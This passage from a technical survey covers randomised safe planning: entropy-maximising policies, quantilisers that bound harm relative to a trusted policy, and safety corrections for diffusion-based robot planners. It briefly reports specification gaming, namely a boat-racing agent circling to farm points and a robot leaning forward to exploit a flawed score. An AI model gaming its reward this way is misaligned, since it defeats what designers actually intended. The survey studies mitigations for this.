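Savas and colleagues prove that the problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. Standard solvers can therefore find a policy arbitrarily close to the best one in polynomial time. The proof also covers the entropy problem that Paruchuri and colleagues had thought was not convex.

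In the first experiment, set in a grid world, raising the time cap from 14 to 60 steps let the agent use many more squares, so it could behave more randomly by taking longer. The agent moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. Because it must complete its task with probability 1, it can never choose a move that might make it slip into a forbidden square.

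The second experiment used five increasingly strict tasks with the same time limit of 33 steps, the shortest expected time for the hardest task. In the easiest task, the agent only had to reach a target and avoid forbidden squares. Each later task added another compulsory stop, and the hardest required four stops in a fixed order. Entropy fell as the tasks became stricter, and so did the number of yes-no questions an observer needed to follow the agent. The number of questions was much lower for the last two tasks because the stops forced the agent along an S-shaped path that left little time for detours. More time would probably have restored some of the randomness.

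The third experiment compared the newer method with BRLP on 200 randomly connected states, including one target and three unsafe states that the agent can't leave. Even the best policy reaches the target only 75% of the time. As the researchers lowered the required probability of reaching the target, the agent became harder to follow but could fail more often. At 50%, following it took about twice as many questions as under BRLP, but a policy that only just meets this requirement ends half of its runs in an unsafe state, compared with a quarter for the safest policy. The comparison favours the newer method because the observer was trying to predict the agent's next state, and BRLP randomises actions without regard to where they lead.

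### Trading success for randomness against an opponent

The programme of Savas and colleagues requires the designer to know every transition probability. In reactive control improvisation, an opponent controls everything outside the planner. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues combine the two in entropy-guided control improvisation, which uses a stochastic game where some events are random and an opponent chooses others. Whatever the opponent does, the planner must always satisfy the hard constraint, satisfy the soft constraint with at least a stated probability, and produce at least a stated amount of causal entropy.

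The algorithm first removes every state from which the opponent could force a violation of the hard constraint. It then looks for the best combinations of success and randomness. If there is no opponent, it does this by maximising

causal entropy + λ × probability of success,

where a larger λ gives more weight to success. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game. A successful ending has the value λ and a failure has the value 0. The worth of an action, Q(s, a), is the average value of the states it leads to, and the value of a state is V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a). As in entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the planner then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a).

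In the courier example, routes A and B are each worth λ and route C is worth 0.98λ, so the robot's probability of taking C is exp(−0.02λ) times its probability of taking A.

| λ | Share of trips on C | Crash risk | Entropy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0.67% | 1.58 bits | 33.3% |
| 20.3 | 25% | 0.5% | 1.56 bits | 37.5% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 0.13% | 1.28 bits | 46.8% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 50% |

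To find a policy with the required entropy, the algorithm doubles λ until the entropy falls to that level or below, then repeatedly halves the range of possible values. If the success rate is still too low at the required entropy, no policy meets both requirements. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues observe that λ = 100 is usually enough to get close to the best success rate. It may not be enough when failures are rare but serious. For example, the courier needs a λ of about 230 to reduce its crash risk to 1 in 10,000.

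They also prove that the set of achievable combinations is convex. If two policies have different success rates and entropies, the planner can always achieve at least the average of their success rates together with at least the average of their entropies. Each further bit of entropy therefore reduces the success rate by at least as much as the one before.

With an opponent, the planner can guarantee only combinations that remain achievable whatever the opponent does. It starts with a policy that provides enough entropy even if the opponent tries to minimise it. If the opponent plays differently, the policy may be on course to provide more entropy than required. The planner then increases λ for the rest of the game, which raises its chance of success while still meeting the entropy requirement.

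The researchers applied the method to a drone that tests how a new delivery drone copes with other traffic. They assumed that the new drone visits four houses in order and reverses direction at each house with a probability between 1% and 2%. The opponent chooses the exact value within this range. If the new drone could turn round at any moment in the model, the test drone would have to stay clear of very unlikely manoeuvres, which would limit the variety of the tests. The researchers used a range because someone would have to measure an exact probability first.

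They computed policies for grids from 4 by 4 to 7 by 7 squares and for 6 to 18 time steps. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the compressed model, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. They did not examine whether the varied flights found more faults in the new drone than ordinary tests would.

These experiments included collision avoidance in the soft constraint for simplicity. A collision therefore counts the same as failing to visit a house, and all of a planner's allowed failures could be collisions. Designers who allow some failures should set a separate limit for each type, or use a hard constraint to rule out the serious ones.

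### Hidden states and unknown models

Planners often can't see their exact state. Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019), in *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability*, prove that an agent with perfect observations can make its trajectory at least as random as an agent with partial observations can. It can do so by simulating the other agent's sensor readings and acting only on those.

Poor sensors also make it much harder to compute the best policy. Hibbard and colleagues therefore limit the planner to a fixed number of memory states, and their algorithm finds a policy that small changes can't improve but that may not be the best overall. In a model with 15 states and sensors that reveal nothing, a planner with one memory state had to take the same action at every step to reach its goal, so its entropy was zero. Adding memory raised the entropy, but only up to five memory states.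 In a smaller example with equally uninformative sensors, two memory states were enough to match the entropy of a fully informed agent.

If the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities either, the agent has to learn by trial and error. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study agents that explore as widely as possible within a limit. Their method maximises

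H(x) − β × (amount by which the policy exceeds the limit)²,

where β now sets the strength of the penalty, and H(x) is the entropy of how the agent divides its time among states and actions. This rewards wide coverage, which is not the same as being hard to predict, since an agent could cover everything in a fixed order.

An earlier method's guarantees covered only the average over all the policies it produced during training. Such an average can hide violations, as an average over trips can, because a policy that is too cautious cancels out one that is too risky. Wolf and colleagues prove that, in expectation, the final policy itself is close to the best entropy and close to meeting the limit. Their proof covers models with finitely many states. The guarantee requires a lot of data, and halving the permitted error multiplies the number of practice runs by about 64.

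They compared the two methods by checking how often the policies from late in training exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01.

| Task | Penalty method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 92% | 51% |
| Swinging up a pole on a moving cart | 94% | 53% |

The proof doesn't cover the second task, because the cart's position and speed are continuous. In both tasks the limit applied to an average over time, so a policy could meet it and still break the underlying rule in some runs. The same method can also limit how far the agent's behaviour departs from that of a policy the designer already has.

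## Limiting risk by staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can limit the probability of harm directly only if they can say what counts as harm. That is hard for a system such as a software agent that handles a company's email, because it could do damage in more ways than anyone can list. But if the designer has a trusted policy with an acceptable record, such as the way the company's staff have handled email so far, they can limit how far the new planner departs from it without defining a safe set.

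### The basic bound

Let P₀(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the trusted policy, and P(τ) its probability under the new one. Suppose no trajectory becomes more than k times as likely, so P(τ) ≤ kP₀(τ) for every τ. If H is the set of harmful trajectories, then

P(H) = Σ P(τ) ≤ k Σ P₀(τ) = kP₀(H),

where both sums run over the trajectories in H. The designer doesn't need to know which trajectories these are. The expected amount of harm also grows by a factor of at most k, provided that harm is never negative.

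Suppose human couriers take route A on 50% of trips, B on 45% and C on 5%, and nobody has noticed that C runs along a drop. If 2% of trips on C end in a crash and the other routes are safe, the couriers crash on 0.1% of all trips. If a robot takes each route at most twice as often as the couriers, it crashes on at most 0.2% of trips. If it chose uniformly, it would take C 6.7 times as often as they do and crash 6.7 times as often.

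The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio P(τ)/P₀(τ), so the designer can compute it from the two policies alone. The cancellation assumes that the transition probabilities are the same under both policies, which is false when an opponent adapts to the policy. For example, the couriers' record of no ambushes is weak evidence that a robot will be safe if its route is easier to predict than theirs were.

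### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a planner of this kind, called a quantiliser, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact probabilities. Actions above the cut-off become 1/q times as likely as before, an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left, and the others get none. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so k = 1/q. If the trusted policy does harm once in 100,000 uses and q is 1%, the quantiliser does harm at most once in 1,000.

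A simple way to get the same bound is to draw 100 plans from the trusted distribution and carry out the one with the highest score. The planner can choose a particular plan only if it appears among the 100 draws, and the chance of that is at most 100 times its probability under the trusted distribution.

Taylor proved that, for a given k, no strategy under the same limit on harm has a higher expected score than one that raises the highest-scoring actions to k times their trusted probability and drops the rest. A strategy that makes any action more than k times as likely as the trusted policy does could break the limit, because all the harm might lie in that action.

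### Why the best-scoring plan has no bound

A planner that always carries out the highest-scoring plan gives that plan a probability of 1. If the trusted policy chooses the same plan once in a million uses, k is a million and the bound is useless. If plans vary continuously, the trusted policy usually gives each exact plan a probability of zero, so no finite k works.

The highest-scoring plan is also one of the most likely to exploit a mistake in the score. Carey mentions a program that learned to circle in a boat-racing game and hit the same boost repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race.

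Penalising unusual plans doesn't limit the risk if the planner still settles on a single plan. *When to use quantilization* points out that many methods that combine imitation with optimisation settle on one, so their possible losses are unlimited.

Some penalties do keep the planner random, but they may still allow very large ratios. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* compares several. A penalty on the logarithm of the largest ratio produces a quantiliser. A penalty on the average logarithm, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, makes each plan's probability proportional to

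P₀(plan) × exp(score/γ),

where γ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose γ = 1, and a bug gives one plan 20 points more than all the others. If the trusted policy chooses that plan once in a million uses, the planner with the KL penalty chooses it 99.8% of the time. A quantiliser with q = 1% chooses it at most once in 10,000 uses.

Carey compared quantilisers with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks, giving each learner a flawed score. In one, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop. The reinforcement learner scored highly on all three tasks but did badly at the real aim, and the quantilisers did better at it. On the hopping task, the quantiliser with q = 1% also did much better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations, but on the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was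 a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. Carey's quantilisers were neural networks that imitated the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the guarantee covers.

### Weak points of the bound

The trusted policy must be safe, and it takes many uses to show that harm is rare. If N independent uses pass without harm, the designer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below the ε for which (1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless uses. After 3,000, the designer can only claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 1% can multiply that rate by up to 100, so its probability of harm is only bounded at 10%.

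Limiting the probability of a harm doesn't limit its severity. If a harm costs £100 million and the trusted policy causes it once in 100,000 uses, the expected cost is £1,000 per use. With q = 1%, the harm can become up to 100 times as likely, which would raise the expected cost to £100,000 per use.

The designer must also count harm separately from benefits. Suppose the trusted policy has effects that the score leaves out, worth +1 on 99% of uses and −99 on the rest. The policy looks harmless on average because these effects cancel out, but a quantiliser with q = 1% would lose 99 every time if the harmful uses were the top-scoring 1%. Carey proves that if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the trusted policy has any guarantee.

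Even a small risk adds up with repeated use. MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, partly because some harms build up over several choices. Suppose a bridge collapses if a courier takes a heavy load across it three days in a row. Human couriers carry heavy loads on a random 1% of days, so the chance for any given three days is one in a million. A quantiliser with q = 1% and a score that rewards weight chooses a heavy load every day. This makes a heavy load on any one day 100 times as likely, but three in a row a million times as likely. If the planner instead ranked complete three-day plans and drew one from the top 1%, the risk of collapse would be at most 1 in 10,000.

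### When ratios multiply over many steps

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, give a bound for planners that choose step by step (the name stands for "Safe Policy Ratio"). Suppose that in every state, no action is more than α times as likely under the new policy as under the trusted one. A trajectory of T steps is then at most αᵀ times as likely, so

new failure rate ≤ αᵀ × trusted failure rate.

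With α = 1.1 and 50 steps, the factor is 117. If the trusted policy fails 1 time in 100,000, the bound is about 1 in 850. To keep the factor below 2 over 50 steps, α must be below 1.014.

The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which the new policy multiplies the probability of every step towards a failure by α. Probabilities add up to 1, so a policy can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely, and the dangerous actions may be among those it makes less likely. The overestimate compounds with each step.

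To enforce the limit, the planner replaces the new policy's action probabilities at each step with the closest probabilities that satisfy the limit. Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. They ran a trusted policy about 10,000 times and found, with high confidence, that it failed at most 0.9% of the time. To keep T low, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and limited each run to 21 steps.

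They then trained policies to reach the goal faster while respecting the limit throughout training. The third column of the table gives an upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from 1,000 test runs.

| α | Bound from the formula | Limit from test runs | Mean steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusted policy) | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 100 | none | about 2.5% | 12.0 |

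The test figure for the trusted policy is higher than 0.9% because it comes from fewer runs. The formula's bound reaches 100% at an α of about 1.25, where the test figure has hardly changed. At α = 100 the formula gives 9 × 10³⁹, which is meaningless as a probability. Accepting a bound of 10% instead of 0.9% made the robot only 2% faster, so the robot gained very little speed in the range where the bound is useful.

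The good results at α = 100 came from the training, not the limit. Another policy had learned to drive straight at the goal, ignoring the hazard, and the limit was applied only after that training. At α = 100 its average path crossed the hazard, and it failed much more often.

A designer with a model of the environment can sometimes avoid multiplying the ratios. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each action in the state where it is taken, the expected harm depends only on x(s, a), the expected number of times the planner takes action a in state s. Requiring x(s, a) ≤ k x₀(s, a) for every state and action, where x₀ is the trusted policy's count, keeps the expected harm to at most k times the trusted policy's, however long the run is. This constraint can be added to the linear programme for constrained MDPs. In the bridge example, the state would have to record how many heavy loads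 had crossed in a row for the harm to add up in this way.

### Setting the limit from recorded harm

The basic bound assumes the worst about where the harm lies. If the designer can recognise harm after it has happened, the trusted policy's records allow a better estimate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the identity

E[harm under π] = E₀[(π(a)/π₀(a)) × harm],

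where π₀ is the trusted policy, π is the new one, and E₀ is an average over the trusted policy's actions. Suppose the trusted policy did harm in 10 of 1,000 recorded uses, and the new policy is half as likely to take the actions responsible. The estimated harm rate is then 0.5%, even if other actions have become twice as likely. The basic bound with k = 2 would allow 2%.

A designer who estimates the risk of many candidate policies and picks the boldest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk the records understate. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by building the candidates in order of boldness. For a cap b, the planner takes each action with a probability proportional to

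min(π(a), b π₀(a)).

As b increases, the policy shifts from the trusted one to the new one. The method raises b from its smallest value until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for one unseen worst case, exceeds the user's limit, then uses the last b that passed. The expected harm is at most the user's limit plus a term that depends on how much the chosen b would change if one record were different. The proof assumes exact weights for the records, but these take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

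After applying the cap b, the planner has to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This can push an action's probability above the cap, so b is not the k of the basic bound. For example, if the trusted policy takes two actions 90% and 10% of the time, and the new policy reverses these figures, a cap of 2 gives 33% and 67% after rescaling. The second action is then 6.7 times as likely as under the trusted policy, despite the cap of 2.

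In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that resembles protein design, in which some sequences are infeasible. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. The method kept this share under control, and with limits above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than without one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A vehicle would need far stricter limits. The guarantee also holds only on average over situations, and the designer may have to recalibrate if the mix of situations changes.

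### How much unpredictability remains

A planner with a limit on its ratios can't take any trajectory that the trusted policy never takes. If the trusted policy always follows the same trajectory, the new planner must follow it too, however large k is.

If the trusted policy is random but uneven, the planner can even it out a little. With k = 2, the robot that learns from the human couriers can take routes A, B and C on 45%, 45% and 10% of trips. This raises the entropy from 1.23 to 1.37 bits and lowers the catch rate from 50% to 45%. Choosing the routes uniformly would require k = 6.7.

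The planner can also become much more predictable than the trusted policy. Suppose we trust the policy of the robot that takes the main road half the time and a random back-street route otherwise. If the main road has the highest score, a quantiliser with q = 1/2 takes it every time, and the entropy falls from 6 bits to zero. The ratio does limit an ambusher's chance of guessing the route in one try, because the largest probability of any trajectory grows by a factor of at most k. If the trusted policy chooses uniformly among 1,024 routes, a quantiliser with q = 1/16 chooses among 64, so the best guess is right 1.6% of the time.

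Cloete and colleagues' method always reduces the spread of the actions. It describes each action with a bell curve, and the ratio of the new curve to the trusted one stays finite in both tails only if the new curve is narrower. With α = 1.1 and one action dimension, the centre of the curve can move by at most 9% of the trusted policy's standard deviation, so a trusted policy with more spread leaves more room for change. A designer who wants an unpredictable planner should therefore randomise the trusted policy first and collect the safety record from the randomised version.

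## Keeping continuous and learned planners inside the safe set

Many robots now learn a randomised policy from human demonstrations, using the same kinds of neural network that generate images. The network outputs each plan as a list of continuous numbers, such as the joint angles of an arm at the next 16 moments. There are infinitely many possible plans, so the designer can't list the safe ones in advance, as was possible in the counter game. Another component has to correct the plans, and how it does so determines how much of their variety remains.

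### How noise becomes a trajectory

Most of these planners use diffusion or flow matching. To train a flow-matching model, an engineer repeatedly picks a demonstrated trajectory a₁ and a list a₀ of random numbers from a normal distribution, then computes a point between them,

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + t a₁,

for a random t between 0 and 1. The network sees aₜ, t and the robot's observations, and learns to predict the direction a₁ − a₀. Many pairs pass through the same point, so what it learns is their average direction. To generate a plan, the planner draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

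In the earlier example, the obstacle has one safe path 1 m to the left of its centre and another 1 m to the right. Suppose half of the demonstrations follow each path, and a single number, −1 or 1, describes each one. At t = 0 the predicted direction points towards the middle, because the noise is independent of the demonstration it is paired with. Later, a positive number is more likely to belong to a pair that ends at 1, so the direction turns towards 1. Every draw above 0 ends at 1 and every draw below 0 ends at −1, so the noise selects either path with equal probability.

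In a flow-matching model, the initial noise is the only source of randomness, so an opponent who guesses the seed can reproduce that noise and the plan. Diffusion models work similarly, but many add fresh noise at every step.

A model trained on demonstrations learns to imitate them, but they may not include the hazards it will meet. In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) trained a simulated arm to move a cube from a shelf to a table, then added obstacles that were not in the demonstrations. The arm hit something in 80% of runs.

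A model can also violate a constraint that its demonstrations satisfied. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) tested an existing diffusion policy that pushes a T-shaped block into place. Although the policy had learned from smooth demonstrations, it exceeded the limit on jerky movement an average of 14 times per episode. They attribute this to the generation process, which leaves small, rapid fluctuations in the plan.

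### Three corrections for one number

Suppose a flow-matching model draws a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the number is safe if it is at least 1. About 16% of draws are safe.

Rejection means drawing again until the result is safe, which takes 6.3 draws on average. It preserves the model's relative likelihoods for the safe values, so values near 1 remain about 4.5 times as common as values near 2.

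A real planner can redraw only a limited number of times. With 20 draws, it fails to find a safe value 3% of the time. If only 1% of draws were safe, it would fail 37% of the time even with 100 draws. On the shelf task, Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed 100 draws per plan, and the arm still collided in 39% of runs.

Projection moves an unsafe draw to the nearest safe value. It needs only one draw, but it moves every draw below 1 to exactly 1, so 84% of outcomes are identical, and an opponent who knows the filter can wait at that point. In more dimensions the outcomes spread along the boundary of the safe set instead of landing on one point, but the opponent still knows the robot will usually skim the edge of the obstacle. A planner that redraws up to 20 times, and projects only if every draw is unsafe, produces exactly 1 just 3% of the time.

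Steering pushes the number a little at each step of generation. Suppose the planner pushes only when the number would otherwise fall below a limit. For a draw z below 1, the limit rises steadily from z to 1, and for a draw above 1, it stays at 1. With very small steps, every draw below 0 ends at exactly 1, so half of all outcomes are exactly 1. A draw between 0 and 1 ends at √(1 + z²), because the model moves the number above the limit in the later steps.

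The table also shows how often an opponent who could cover any range 0.2 wide would be right. In each case, they should cover the range from 1 to 1.2.

| Correction | Outcomes at exactly 1 | Outcomes from 1 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0% | 27% |
| Steering | 50% | 75% |
| Projection | 84% | 88% |

The figures for steering depend on the schedule. If the limit starts far below all the draws and rises steeply to 1, it reaches every draw below 1 near the end, and 84% of outcomes are again exactly 1. Steering can also change draws that were already safe. Under the first schedule, draws between 1 and 1.41 all end at 1.41, because they would otherwise have dipped below 1 on the way.

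### Steering by the gradient of a cost

Gradient guidance, the most common kind of steering, uses a penalty instead of a firm limit. The designer makes the penalty grow as the plan approaches an obstacle, and the planner pushes each step in the direction that lowers it. The penalty is meaningful only for a finished plan, so the planner evaluates it on the model's current estimate of the finished plan.

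That estimate is an average over all the plans that the noisy number could still become. In the example with left and right manoeuvres, suppose the number is 0.1 at t = 0.5. The pairs passing through this point end at 1 with probability 60% and at −1 with probability 40%, so the estimate is 0.2, which is inside the obstacle. In a robot arm example from Bhattacharya and colleagues, two sets of joint angles put the hand within 0.02 mm of the same place, but their average puts it 31 cm away. A gradient computed at that average gives little information about how to improve either set.

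Guidance replaces the average gradient of the cost, E[∇L(a₁)], with the gradient at the average, ∇L(E[a₁]). The two are equal if the cost is quadratic, but the cost of a hard constraint is far from quadratic because it jumps at the boundary.

*Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (Jung, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a better estimate helps. Its method also evaluates unfinished plans by estimating how they may turn out, but it doesn't use gradients. In a cluttered test scene, it succeeded safely in 1% of runs with no extra denoising steps before each estimate, and in 73% with ten.

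### Redrawing near the nearest safe plan

CS-Pi combines projection with rejection. It uses the projected plan only as a starting point for another draw:

1. Draw a plan from the model.
2. Find the nearest safe plan, and let δ be the distance to it. If δ is close enough to zero, use the plan that the model drew.
3. Otherwise, mix the nearest safe plan with fresh noise, giving the safe plan a weight of n = k/(k + δ) and the noise a weight of 1 − n.
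4. Run the model from t = n to t = 1 to turn this mixture into a new plan, and return to step 2.

A plan that was far from safe gets more noise, so the model can switch to a different manoeuvre. The designer chooses k. The method becomes rejection as k approaches zero and projection as k grows without limit.

In the one-number example with k = 1, suppose the first draw is −1. The nearest safe value is 1, so δ = 2 and n = 1/3. The next draw has a mean of 0.45, a standard deviation of 0.89 and a 27% chance of being safe, compared with 16% for a new independent draw. If the first draw is 0.5, the next has a 41% chance of being safe, but 78% of its safe results are below 1.5, compared with 58% under rejection. The method therefore concentrates safe values near the boundary, though it doesn't put them all at the same point.

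The results table covers 150 runs of the shelf task. A run counts as a safe success if the arm moves the cube to the table without a collision.

| Method | Safe successes | Runs with a collision | Network calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3% | 80% | 240 |
| Gradient guidance | 32% | 0.7% | 240 |
| Rejection | 35% | 39% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55% | 6% | 240 |
| CS-Pi | 81% | 3% | 271 |

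Guidance and projection kept the arm away from the obstacles, but they often kept it away from the cube too. CS-Pi's figure varies between evaluations, and four more evaluations at the same setting averaged 76%. When a real arm had to put an apple on a plate, CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 of 20 trials and projection in 8, a difference too small to rule out chance.

If no draw is safe after a fixed number of rounds, CS-Pi can project the last one onto the safe set. On the real arm, about 5% of plans needed this projection, which was only approximate and typically left the planned motion about 1 cm inside an obstacle's modelled boundary. The researchers also have no proof that the loop ends with a safe plan. Each plan covers only a short stretch of motion, so a plan that is safe over that stretch can still lead the arm into a state it can't recover from.

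Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how likely the corrected plans were under the original model, but not how diverse they were. In a small diagnostic experiment that gives some indication of diversity, they trained a model with two equally likely modes, then covered the left one with an obstacle. Of 500 draws, 241 landed in the blocked mode. Rejection moved 92.5% of these to the right-hand mode, CS-Pi moved 85.9%, and projection moved none.

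Counting all 500 draws, CS-Pi therefore leaves about 93% of outcomes on the right, and the choice of side has an entropy of 0.36 bits. Projection keeps almost one full bit of entropy because it leaves the blocked draws on the left, at the edge of the obstacle. But the model would rarely generate those actions, and they may not work on a real task. Projection would rank higher on entropy alone, so a designer should count only the variety among plans that also complete the task.

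### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h(x) that is at least 0 when state x is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The system may move towards the boundary, but the closer it is, the more slowly it must approach, and at the boundary it may not go any further.

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, and α is 1 per second. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m away, and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away. At each moment, the filter finds the smallest change to the planner's command that makes it satisfy the rule. Finding this change usually means solving a quadratic programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

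For the vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s², h must also allow for the braking distance, so one choice is the distance to the wall minus v²/10, where v is the speed. The function then becomes negative as soon as a crash is unavoidable.

Like projection, the filter can remove randomness. At 0.5 m from the wall, it reduces proposed approach speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s all to 0.5 m/s.

Engineers can also apply the rule to the generation of a plan instead of to the robot's motion. The difficulty is that the initial noise almost always breaks the constraint. Gadginmath and colleagues solve this by adding an allowance ε to h. It starts large enough to cover the initial violation and shrinks to zero by the last step. At each step, the planner

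1. computes the model's next move, including any random noise the model adds,
2. finds the smallest push that keeps h + ε from falling too fast towards zero, and
3. applies the move and the push together.

If h + ε is never negative and ε ends at zero, the finished plan has h ≥ 0. The planner knows the random noise before it chooses the push, so it can allow for the noise exactly, which it could not do for a gust of wind. The proof covers the exact rule, but the program uses a straight-line approximation of h at each step. This could let small violations through, though the researchers saw none in their experiments.

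They also bound how far the pushes change the distribution of plans. If uₖ is the push at step k, gₖ the noise level and Δt the length of a step, the KL divergence between the corrected and original distributions is at most

½ E[Σ ‖uₖ‖² Δt / gₖ²].

Pushes therefore add the least to the bound early in generation, when there is the most noise. The bound doesn't apply to flow-matching models that add no noise after the start, because their gₖ is zero.

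Gadginmath and colleagues measured diversity after correction, but only for images. They required every bedroom image to show a particular window in a particular place, then compared the rest of each image using the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. The score was 7.35 for 500 uncorrected images and between 6.62 and 6.66 with the constraint, depending on how the allowance shrank, so about 90% of the diversity remained. The researchers think the score dropped because fewer kinds of room suit the window, rather than because of damage from the pushes, but they didn't test this separately.

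In another image experiment, the picture could contain either of two windows. The method produced both across several seeds, so a barrier function can leave a random choice between separate safe options.

In the block-pushing task, the same method reduced violations of the smoothness limit from 14 per episode to none. The average reward stayed at 0.92, and the time to generate a plan rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds. The researchers didn't measure how varied the robot's movements were.

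### Correcting a plan in one step

Barrier functions can make generation slow, because the rule is reliable only if the planner corrects the plan at many small steps. *ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that learns the average direction over a long interval, so it can produce a plan in a single step. But a plan that satisfies the ordinary rule at the start of such a long step may be far outside the safe set at the end. ASAP therefore checks the plan that the step would lead to. If any point of that plan falls short of the current limit, ASAP moves that point straight towards the nearest safe place by exactly the missing distance.

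The first three numerical columns below compare methods on a large maze with two obstacles that weren't in the training data. A violation of zero means the plan satisfies every constraint.

| Method | Mean violation | Mean score | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, no correction | 0.42 | 1.46 | 0.01 |
| ASAP | 0 | 1.46 | 0.06 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0 | 1.30 | 15.5 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 1.46 | 17.1 |
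| SAD-Flower | 0 | 1.44 | 35.8 |
| CoBL | 0 | 0.79 | 2.3 |

SafeFlowMatcher, SafeDiffuser and SAD-Flower use barrier functions with many small steps. CoBL uses barrier functions only as guidance, and it violated constraints on two other tasks.

The maze result is for the one-step version, which Huang and colleagues show is the same as projecting the finished plan. It is fast, but it shares projection's drawback that any point that would have been inside an obstacle ends up exactly on its edge. With several steps, the method can do better than projection. With four steps, ASAP scored 1.75 on a block-stacking task, against 1.15 for projecting only the finished plan and 1.45 for projecting at every step. The scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.9.

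The guarantee covers each listed point of the plan separately. It doesn't guarantee that the robot can move safely from one point to the next, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. In their main comparisons, they report violations, planning time and task scores, but not diversity.

### Predictive safety filters

A barrier function judges one moment at a time, and finding a suitable h can be difficult. A predictive safety filter looks ahead instead. At each time step, it

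1. takes the planner's proposed trajectory,
2. searches for the closest trajectory over the next few seconds that the robot can follow without breaking a constraint,
3. carries out only the first action of that trajectory, and
4. repeats the process from the new state.

To ensure step 2 always has a solution, designers often require each trajectory to end in a state where the robot is known to be able to stay safe, such as standing still out of the way. If the filter finds nothing better at the next time step, the robot can follow the rest of the previous trajectory and then stay there.

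Most such filters compare the result with a single proposed trajectory, which can leave a robot stuck when that trajectory is blocked. Suppose a planner passes 1 m to the left (−1) with probability 70% and 1 m to the right (1) with probability 30%, but a wall rules out every position below 0.5. A filter given only the more likely manoeuvre chooses 0.5, the closest allowed position to −1, and the robot ends up against the wall.

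Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all the manoeuvres at once. They describe the planner's output as a mixture of bell curves, one around each manoeuvre, and search for the safe trajectory with the highest probability density under the mixture,

minimise −log Σ αₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ),

where αₘ is the weight of manoeuvre m, μₘ its average trajectory and Σₘ its spread. If each curve in the example has a standard deviation of 0.25 m, the position 0.5 is six standard deviations from the left-hand manoeuvre and two from the right-hand one. The filter therefore chooses a position very close to 1, where the density is highest.

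The test used a simulated car that could park in any of four places. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the planner initially preferred. The table shows how many of 50 runs reached a parking place with filters that looked 1 or 2 seconds ahead.

| What the filter considers | Wall, 1 s | Wall, 2 s | No wall, 1 s | No wall, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred manoeuvre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
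| Each manoeuvre separately, then the best result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All manoeuvres together | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The new filter succeeded in 98 of 100 scenarios with a 1-second horizon and in 99 with a 2-second horizon. The car never collided under any of the filters, so the new filter improved only task completion. With no wall and a 2-second horizon, the simpler filter did just as well. Jun and Joa don't require each trajectory to end in a state with a known safe continuation, so they can't guarantee that the filter will find a safe trajectory at the next time step.

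The filter uses the planner's different manoeuvres to find a way through, but it doesn't choose among them at random. Without the wall in the left–right example, the filter would always pass on the left, and the entropy of the choice would fall from 0.88 bits to zero. Jun and Joa didn't measure diversity. A designer who wants to keep that diversity could identify the manoeuvres the car can complete safely, draw one at random, and have the filter follow it until the car has parked.

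### Backup trajectories

Another kind of filter keeps a way out ready at all times. Before the robot starts, it must have a verified way to stop. The filter then repeats these steps:

1. Take the next short piece of the planner's trajectory and add a manoeuvre that brings the robot to a safe stop.
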